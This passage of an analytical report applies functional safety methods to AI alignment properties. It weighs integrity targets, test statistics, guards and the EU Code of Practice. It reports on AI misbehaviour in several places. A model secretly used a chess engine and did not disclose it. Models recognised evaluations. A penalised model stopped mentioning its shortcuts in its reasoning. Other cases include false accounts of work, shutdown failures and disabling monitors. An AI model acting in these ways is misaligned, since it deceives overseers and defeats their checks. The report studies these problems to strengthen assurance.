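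The cited definitions fairly directly classify a misspecified goal as a hazard, which causes a hazardous event when the system acts on it. The size of the harm doesn't affect this classification, because severity is part of the risk. If the hospital assistant has learned to approve whatever doctors want, that disposition is the hazard, the release of an overdose is the hazardous event, and injury to a single patient is enough to count as harm. A regulator may still limit its scope to catastrophes without changing these classifications.

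Multiplying probability by severity creates another difficulty. The York researchers observe that if a model could destroy humanity, the severity appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) eases the problem. ALARP allows a company to stop adding protection when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

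This helps only if the severity is finite. If it were infinite, even the smallest reduction in probability would justify any expense. If extinction instead means eight billion deaths, cutting its probability from two in a million to one in a million prevents 8,000 deaths on average, and a company can weigh its costs against that. Someone who also counts future generations would get a much larger number.

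The researchers call deriving safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for safety cases about advanced AI, because the field lacks the regulations and standards that supply such requirements in other fields. Their argument includes goals and evidence for alignment but no requirement derived from a specific injury. The debate-based safety case also lacks such a requirement and leaves its tolerable error rate unspecified.

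They also show how a safety measure can create a new hazard. In their example, a developer uses human feedback to train a model not to help with weapons, and accepts that this training may make the model more sycophantic. A hazard analyst would have to record the sycophancy separately, because the people it might hurt, such as a user with delusions, are different from those the training protects.

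### Whether anyone can list all the hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. Their taxonomy covers the broad categories, and assessors fill in the individual hazards for each system.

Standard hazard analysis goes through a fixed list of a machine's functions. A household robot controlled by a language model has no such list, because its owner can give it any spoken or written instruction. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify hazards from those instructions instead. Its software picks out the risk factors in a scenario, looks up their physical properties in rules written by experts, and asks a language model how those properties could combine to hurt someone.

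In one scenario, a robot is delivering hot soup when a child who is playing runs in front of it. The robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills onto the child. The derived requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot and a collision is possible. An analyst who examined "deliver" and "stop" separately could easily miss this hazard, since each function seems safe by itself. This is a good safety requirement, but it concerns braking rather than any alignment property.

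Chen and colleagues expanded 48 scenarios into 365, considering up to three risk factors at once. This limit can leave out many combinations. With 20 factors, for example, there are 1,350 ways to choose one, two or three, and another 4,845 ways to choose four. The method would miss a hazard that needs four factors, and might miss one that depends on a property the experts left out of the rules.

A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to reason step by step without the rules, it once listed six variations on the danger of slipping. Human reviewers called this sort of output "correct nonsense". For finding rare hazards, they gave this approach 5.29 out of 10 and a model with simpler instructions 6.43. A language model acting as judge ranked the two in the opposite order. Both the reviewers and the judge model scored the full method above both,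 but the judge model's scores were generally about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers'.

No one has a complete list of hazards to compare these results with, but two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many were missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 100 in total, and the teams have missed about 30 of them. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same hazards, which is likely if they rely on the same language model.

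### Whether a second analyst would agree

Repeatability is a separate problem from completeness. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make analysts' judgements open to inspection. Such variation is reasonable in exploratory work but more of a problem in a safety case, where a missing hazard means a missing requirement.

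*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) measured some of this variation using language models as the analysts. Five models did STPA on the same three systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183.

The software made every model consider the same four kinds of unsafe action for each control action it listed. Each control action can therefore yield at most four unsafe actions, so Claude Sonnet 4 must have listed at least 46 control actions per system on average, while GPT-4o could have reached its total with about 11. The difference in totals must come from how finely the models divided control into separate actions, or from how often they dismissed a possibility as not applicable. Requiring an analyst to consider all four kinds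 doesn't help with control actions the analyst never listed.

Results varied less between runs of the same model than between models. When four of the five models were rerun with different random seeds, the number of unsafe actions varied by no more than 12% in 11 of 12 cases. A company that repeats an analysis with one model could therefore get reassuringly stable results that conflict with another model's.

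Agreement between models is hard to measure. An early version of the tool reported 100% disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words instead still missed many paraphrases, and matching by meaning raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points.

Assigning an integrity level to a hazard may be harder than describing the hazard. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real car projects, all about a car that accelerates or drives when it shouldn't. Engineers had already given each case the ratings that determine its integrity level under ISO 26262. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of these cases.

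The models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk. But the best score for getting the causal chain right was 0.2 out of 1, so the researchers' description of the hazard accounts as plausible seems too favorable. For integrity levels, the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

Asking the models to reason step by step often made their ratings less safe. Of the cases that needed an integrity level, the models wrongly assigned 14.9% to ordinary quality control without step-by-step reasoning and 41.0% with it. An engineer who trusted those ratings would have left many dangerous events without a safety requirement.

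Two human engineers agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions before a third settled their differences. This is much better, but the engineers were reviewing an existing analysis, and two people starting from scratch would probably agree less often. The cases also all concern one familiar car malfunction. Nobody has comparable figures for engineers rating deception by a general-purpose model, where there are fewer accidents to learn from.

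### An analysis that led to honesty requirements

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool, which is a general-purpose model with a specific job. An engineer who relies on it could approve a dangerous brake because the tool cited a safety standard that doesn't exist or left out a hazard. They derived 29 rules from such hazards. Eight govern the surrounding software, for example by requiring a log of every call to the model, and the other 21 govern the analysis the model writes.

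Several of those 21 rules are about honesty. The model must not fabricate anything, must disclose the limits of its analysis, and must not claim that a product complies with a standard. Of the analyses described here, this one comes closest to deriving an alignment property from a hazard. The researchers could do this because the tool has one purpose and they could describe who relies on its output.

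They then tested whether the rules changed the model's behaviour by writing 20 requests designed to provoke failures, such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts, and scoring each response from 0 to 2.

| Instructions given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 |
| The 21 specific rules | 1.85 |

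The share of requests that the model handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80% with the specific rules, while the general list made no measurable difference. This supports the functional safety view that a requirement should specify the failure it is meant to prevent.

The test was small, with only twenty requests, and they targeted the kinds of failure the rules describe, which gave the specific rules an advantage. A list of principles in a prompt is also a poor substitute for training a model to be honest. The tool doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions, because separate software checks every cited standard against a reference list. If the software finds an error, it blocks the finished report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

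## Can an integrity target be set and demonstrated for an alignment property?

The hospital's targets were fairly loose. For example, its assistant was allowed to pass one unsuitable dose in 100, and about 300 tests without a failure would support a claim that it met that target. It is harder for a developer to support a claim that a general-purpose model is honest or corrigible, because people use the model far more often and in many more ways.

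### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000.

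If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces 10,000 failures a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a failure rate of one in 100 million, and testers would need 300 million failure-free trials to demonstrate it.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without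 failing.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system with the same target received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, since a company can run many copies in parallel, and 30,000 short conversations are affordable. But someone also has to judge each answer. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the simulated environment and the test oracle, which determines whether each output is correct.

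Suppose another AI model judges the answers and wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000. That gives about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, which people can check by hand. Missing one kind of lie every time is a much worse error, because then even 30 million clean results give no upper bound on how often the tested model tells that kind of lie.

### Choosing the number

An integrity target has to be derived from a tolerable rate of harm, but for a general disposition nobody knows what fraction of failures lead to harm. If one in 100,000 of the 10,000 daily failures injured somebody, there would be about 37 injuries a year. If one in ten million did, there would be about one every three years, even though the model's failure rate is the same. That fraction depends on what other companies build with the model, so its developer can pick a target but has no way to derive it from a tolerable rate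 of harm.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in assuring critical software, offer a rough scale in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest assurance with one in a million, and strong assurance with one in a billion, and they suggest one in a trillion for existential risks. They call these allocations speculative, because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do. They also suggest that a general-purpose model should perhaps have stronger assurance than any single application, since it faces the demands of all of them.

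Current measurements don't meet even the weak level. Mythos 5.1 gave clear-cut false accounts of its work in 0.18% of training episodes, or about one in 560, and the shutdown failures that Biyani and colleagues measured were more frequent overall. A few thousand tests are enough to measure rates this high, so for now the shortage of tests is often a smaller problem than the failures already found.

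Benchmarks also tend to omit the statistics that a target needs. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass and fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguished between severity levels, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for them. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, so that readers don't mistake resistance to a set of prompts for general safety.

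### Why the assumptions fail for language models

The formula 3/n assumes independent trials. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably, and test results depend heavily on which inputs are chosen. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and has a program reword each one 300 times. If the rewording makes no difference to the model, the 30,000 tests amount to only 100 independent trials. Passing every test then shows only that the failure rate is below 3%, which is 300 times the 0.01% bound the developer might report.

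The formula also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. At one failure in 10,000 attempts, a user who makes 10,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. If the user posts the successful prompt online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program could seem much more reliable to one user than to another, and that nobody could predict its reliability in one environment from measurements made in a different one. Bloomfield and Rushby say valid tests must be a random sample of actual use, and that typical AI benchmarks don't meet this standard.

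A small experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test its ability, but left a chess engine within reach. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition saying that "your own ability" meant the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The difference is too large to be chance, but five attempts without engine use only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate under the new wording is below about 45%. Neither result can be used to predict the rate under a third wording.

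Retraining also resets the count. If a developer finds a lie on trial 29,000 and retrains the model to remove it, the first 28,999 trials tested the model as it was before the change.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pressure valve, a language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who tracked only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

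A model may internally distinguish evaluation from real use even if it never mentions the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models and found that all of them represented the two differently in at least some layers.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Some research cited in *A Model Organism* found that making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Another study added statements about being tested to the written reasoning of publicly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

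In the worst case, a model that recognises 45.5% of 30,000 tests would behave perfectly in all of those, leaving 16,350 informative tests. If it passed those too, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 5,450 instead of one in 10,000. That is a modest loss, but the calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. Tests for the most dangerous behaviour often involve strange situations, such as an unguarded chance to disable monitoring, so they may be the easiest to recognise, which would leave the weakest evidence for the failures that matter most.

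### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, meaning actions hidden from the people they work for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that they also found the rate of covert actions changed when they inserted or removed reasoning about being evaluated. A fall in covert actions after training could therefore mean that the model became less inclined to hide things or that it became better at noticing tests. Only the first would protect anyone in real use. Until someone separates the two, the lower rate can't serve as evidence for an integrity target.

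Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, measures which pressures in reinforcement learning (training by reward) make such traits more common, and applies the method to training against scheming. If the method works well, developers could explain why they expect a low rate of deception, as well as report how often they have observed it. Engineers rely heavily on such explanations for other critical software. But explaining why a trait becomes rarer would not by itself establish a limit on how often it causes harm.

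### When training changes the evidence

Monitors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which seems to offer better evidence than its answers alone. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that when Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, the penalty accidentally reached its reasoning too. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

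Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the same training. If the shortcuts themselves increased by as much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

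This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the direction of the change would worry a safety engineer. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. To use a model's reasoning as evidence, a developer would have to show that no part of the training rewarded the model for making that reasoning look good.

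### What a safety integrity level can claim

Conventional software has a version of the same problem, and safety integrity levels (SILs) don't fully solve it. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what they were entitled to claim after following the practices recommended for a level. They also found little hard evidence that the practices work.

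They also argued that careful design and code review, which aim to remove every fault, support a claim that a program may be perfect but don't directly support a claim that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. In their view, standards that link these practices to such failure rates confuse how reliable a program is with how confident anyone should be in it.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

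Littlewood and Strigini defend attaching probabilities to design faults, which some engineers reject entirely. Their reason is that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another has to argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. How low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common belief that they set a universal limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

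These criticisms apply more strongly to a possible "SIL for honesty". IEC 61508 at least draws on decades of practice with conventional programs. Nobody has shown that a particular way of training a model gives a known rate of dishonesty, so there is no obvious list of practices to prescribe at each level.

### Levels triggered by capability

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, and Anthropic introduced AI safety levels in 2023. Both resemble SILs in that a higher level calls for more protection, but they depend on what a model can do, whereas a SIL depends on how much risk reduction a hazard needs.

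| | Safety integrity level | Critical capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What determines it | The risk reduction one hazard needs | What the model can do in a field such as cyberattacks |
| What it applies to | One safety function in one application | The model, whatever other companies build with it |
| Target failure rate | Part of the level | Not part of the level |
| If someone adds an independent barrier | The required level can fall | The level stays the same |

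If the hospital adds a dose-checking program, its assistant can have a looser integrity target even though the underlying model's capabilities stay the same. A new version of that model could also become capable of helping to make a biological weapon without any change in how often the hospital needs the assistant to stop an overdose.

These frameworks have also covered alignment less than capability. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four fields, which are weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds capability levels for loss of control and a separate assessment of alignment that covers cheating and overreach.

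Capability levels are useful for deciding when a hazard deserves serious analysis, and a developer could then derive a target from that analysis. Suppose ten groups a year try to get help with a weapon, one in 100 of those that succeed carries out an attack, and society tolerates one such attack in 10,000 years. The chance p that a group gets past the model's safeguards must satisfy

10 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001, so p ≤ 0.001

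That limit applies to all of a group's attempts combined, so if each group makes 1,000 independent attempts, the safeguards can fail on no more than about one attempt in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million failure-free tests. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But without some estimate, a developer can say that its safeguards are stronger than before, not whether they are strong enough.

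### Evidence from design and from use

Aircraft software meets targets that testing alone could not demonstrate, because engineers also examine how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, the same run would give only even odds of another n. Engineers can therefore start with a small fleet. If a new system needed 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and the first year's flights would supply evidence for the second.

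A general-purpose model could gather experience much faster than an aircraft. At 100 million uses a day, it would have its 300 million trials in three days. But its developer would have to notice the failures, which might already have hurt people. A gradual release limits the damage, although early users still take a larger share of the risk. It also works best when the developer already has good reasons for confidence in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think today's neural networks are too opaque for anyone to get that confidence by examining them.

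Without that confidence, the developer has to rely mostly on a clean test record, which helps to explain why the safety cases criticised in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* focus on the finished model.

Near misses can provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. If a self-driving car is supposed to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, engineers can count how often it comes closer without hitting anyone. Similarly, the hospital could count the unsuitable doses that the assistant passes and the dose-checking program then holds. These are far more common than overdoses, so the hospital would notice a deterioration sooner. Like the other evidence, though, the count would apply mainly to the hospital's own assistant and much less to the general model.

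### Trusting a guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that check what it does, rather than trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training. They argue partly that language models work by statistical association and lack an explicit model of the world. This argument looks less convincing for current models, but the proposal requires only the weaker premise that nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to vouch for it.

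Using a conventional program as well as the assistant reduces the testing needed. Suppose the hospital can accept one undetected overdose for every 10,000 unsuitable doses that doctors order. If it relies on the assistant alone, it needs about 30,000 failure-free tests. If a conventional program misses only one in 1,000 of those doses, the assistant may miss one in ten of the ones the program misses. Supporting these figures would take about 3,000 failure-free tests of the program, perhaps fewer with a code review, and about 30 of the assistant.

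Those 30 tests must use doses that the program has missed, because a dose that gets past one check may also be hard for the other to catch. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that even independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that independence can't feasibly be proved.

A guard also has to be able to assess the situation without relying on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation can check the drone's position, and conventional guidance can turn it back. The hospital's dose-checking program is the same kind of guard. A guard that had to read doctors' notes would probably need a language model, and that model would need assurance too.

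Sometimes it is better to simplify the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an automated shuttle bus could run on its own track, so that it no longer needs to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the hospital could require doctors to enter allergies from a fixed list. This would take doctors more time, but an ordinary program could then do the check.

Guards help the developer of a general-purpose model much less. When someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, the right response depends on whether they are improving their English or hiding plagiarism, and a guard can't detect which. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards for such models can't provide assurance. They would still like developers to include them, so that people who build particular applications can adapt them.

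Guards also need outputs they can check. If a reliable verification tool proves that an AI-written program meets its specification, it doesn't matter whether the AI was honest about how it wrote the program. No such tool exists for a research strategy, and Bloomfield and Rushby see little automated alternative to asking a different AI system. An AI company that delegates its research to agents therefore still has to rely partly on the agents' dispositions, but it has no derived integrity target for those dispositions and too little evidence to demonstrate that they meet one.

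## What do existing and proposed AI standards require?

None of the main AI standards and rules seems to set an integrity target for AI agents' dispositions. Some leave the target to the organisation that builds or uses the system, while others set thresholds for what a model can do. They differ more on the other four links. The most detailed of them, a European code of practice for general-purpose models, lists several specific alignment failures.

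### AI in safety functions

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469, their guidance on AI in safety systems, with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is still in draft and has three parts, one each for requirements, guidance and examples. Serbia's standards institute lists the examples part as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

A project description from the German standards body DIN covers three uses of AI: within a safety function, in a system that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and in designing, developing or checking safety functions.

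In its *New Work Item Proposal*, BSI, DIN's British counterpart, reports that the scope is unchanged from TR 5469. It says the main change is that the first part sets requirements, whereas TR 5469 contained only guidance, and that the second part remains guidance.

TS 22440 applies to all types of AI technology unless it states otherwise, and it covers machine learning in detail. Generative models therefore seem to be in scope, although the scope statement doesn't name them. This scope is more useful to the hospital than to the developer of the model its assistant runs on. Engineers are supposed to use TS 22440 together with an existing functional safety standard, so somebody must already have a safety function that addresses a specific hazardous event. The hospital can identify such a function, but a developer that only wants its model to be honest has no safety function to apply the specification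 to.

### Risks to the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both from 2023, are about how an organisation manages AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison led by the University of Oxford (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its processes to achieve its objectives. It describes ISO/IEC 23894 as applying the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI.

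ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a hospital's objectives need not include its patients' health. The standard also allows an organisation to transfer a risk to someone else. If the hospital buys insurance against claims for overdoses, it protects its finances without making its patients safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves such options out of its review because they don't reduce harm. It draws more on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

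Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, how it will determine the level of risk, and how several risks might combine or follow one another. The hospital could use this to build a complete trace by choosing patient injury as the consequence, setting a tolerable rate and working back to the assistant. But it could also choose lost revenue as the consequence. The standard makes top management responsible for such choices.

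The 2026 Oxford paper points out that both standards mainly address AI built for narrow purposes, and that experts wrote them largely before general-purpose models became important. This limitation matters more for the general-purpose model inside the hospital's assistant than for the assistant itself, which is built for one purpose.

### Europe's draft standard on AI risk

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, which is closer to functional safety. It is one of several standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. The committee finalised a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before opening it to public comment, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

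The version for comment is CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dated May. Finland took comments from 10 May to 9 July, according to its standards body SFS (2026), and Germany from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the risk management standard, prEN 18228, as still under development, but lists EN 18286, a companion standard on quality management, as published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 takes legal effect.

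The draft on risk sets out a process in much the same order as IEC 61508. According to *AI Risk Management*, a summary from the Greek standards body ELOT, the provider of an AI system identifies its hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work, throughout the system's life. The process covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it would include refusing a job applicant because of race, even though the applicant suffers no injury. ETUC adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

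The provider must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. IEC 61508 doesn't supply a tolerable rate of harm either, but a regulator or the plant's owner often sets one. If the software company is the provider of the hospital's assistant, it would set the criteria for overdoses caused by its own product. If the hospital wanted a stricter limit, it would have to negotiate one.

A standard for AI systems can treat a model's dispositions as causes of hazards, but it doesn't put the same duty on a company that supplies only the model.

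### Failures of alignment in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has separate rules for such companies. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool and confirms that it is an adequate way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

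That chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the drafting said in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

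*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of systemic risk that a developer has to consider. These include capabilities, such as being able to automate AI research, as well as "affordances" and features of the setting, such as access to tools and the number of users. The list also includes propensities, or a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, which are the same kind of thing as alignment properties. All three properties examined here have a counterpart in the list.

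| Alignment property | Closest propensities in the Code |
|---|---|
| Honesty | A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive; a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources |
| Corrigibility | Harmful resistance to having its goals changed; power-seeking |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Unreliable performance |

The list also includes misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, disregard for the law and collusion with other AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise notes that developers have to consider tendencies, such as hallucination, as well as capabilities.

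The Code defines deception unusually widely, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in other people, whatever the model believes. Read literally, this would include a chatbot that sincerely gives everyone the same outdated dose for a drug, which would count as inaccurate but not as a lie under the MASK benchmark. A hazard analyst might prefer the wider definition, because the wrong dose can harm a patient whether or not the chatbot believes it is correct. But the definition also includes a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Better medical data would correct the dose but wouldn't prevent the underperformance, so an analyst should record the two separately.

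### Whether the Code requires a causal path

A developer that follows the Code first compiles a list of possible systemic risks and examines their sources. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then develops scenarios for each risk and models it. The Code defines this modelling as specifying the "pathways" by which the risk might materialise. Finally, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

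The Code therefore requires a causal path to each systemic risk, but does not require a path from every propensity to a harm. A developer could list power-seeking, deception and unreliable performance as sources of risk, but describe only how power-seeking might lead to a loss of control. In the terms of IEC 61508, developers must trace forward from a list of risks but need not trace backward from each property they want the model to have.

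The Code also requires a specification of how the model is supposed to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank different kinds of instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. "The model shall be honest" could be one of these principles, but no rule requires the developer to state which risk it controls.

The Code comes closest to tracing an alignment property to a hazard in its treatment of loss of control. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and says it may emerge from misalignment, deception, resistance to goal changes or power-seeking. This links corrigibility to a named risk, but not to an injury. Under IEC 61508, an analyst would still have to determine what the model is connected to and whom it could injure.

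The Code requires developers to estimate severity, which they can't do without some idea of what the harm would be. This gives them only a fairly weak incentive to identify the harm, because the Code accepts an estimate such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

### Tiers and evidence in the Code

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets measurable tiers. These must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities. For the four risks that every developer has to consider, the Code doesn't allow other criteria in place of tiers. Suppose two models are equally able to switch off the software that monitors them, but one does so in one of every 100 opportunities and the other in one of every million. A developer that uses only capabilities would put both in the same tier, although the first does it 10,000 times as often. The developer still has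 to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and include a safety margin, and it could account for the difference in doing so.

The rules on evidence are stricter. A developer must show that its evaluations are valid, that others can reproduce them, and that they indicate how the model behaves outside the test, which it might do partly by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for evaluating most systemic risks. Independent outsiders must usually test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

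The developer sends its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like but are far too few to check a failure rate, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

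In the same report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue, and what it assumed about how customers would use the model. A car parts supplier gives the carmaker similar assumptions in a safety manual. Under the Code, however, the developer sends the report to the regulator and has to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The hospital might therefore never see an assumption that its use of the model violates.

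An overdose in a single hospital would not normally be a systemic risk. Such a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The rules on serious incidents cover individual injuries, but only after they happen. If the model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to a person's death, the developer must report it within 10 days of finding out. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The developer must also investigate the causes. If the patient in the heparin example died, the developer would have to investigate how the model contributed, but only once it learned of the death.

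### Company frameworks and California's law

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each of its thresholds as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. An engineer could trace a threshold to a path and the path to a harm, which is more traceability than in most alignment research. But like other capability levels, these thresholds include no target failure rate.

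OpenAI also keeps a threat model for each category it tracks, and Meta bases its thresholds on scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe. Alignment gets less attention, and only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly name misalignment or loss of control among the threats they cover. METR reports that some frameworks evaluate deceptive alignment, but lists it among capabilities. This classification is odd because two models could be equally able to deceive their developers while only one is inclined to.

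A few companies include more ordinary harms. Cohere covers illegal discrimination and insecure code, and NVIDIA covers discrimination on a large scale.

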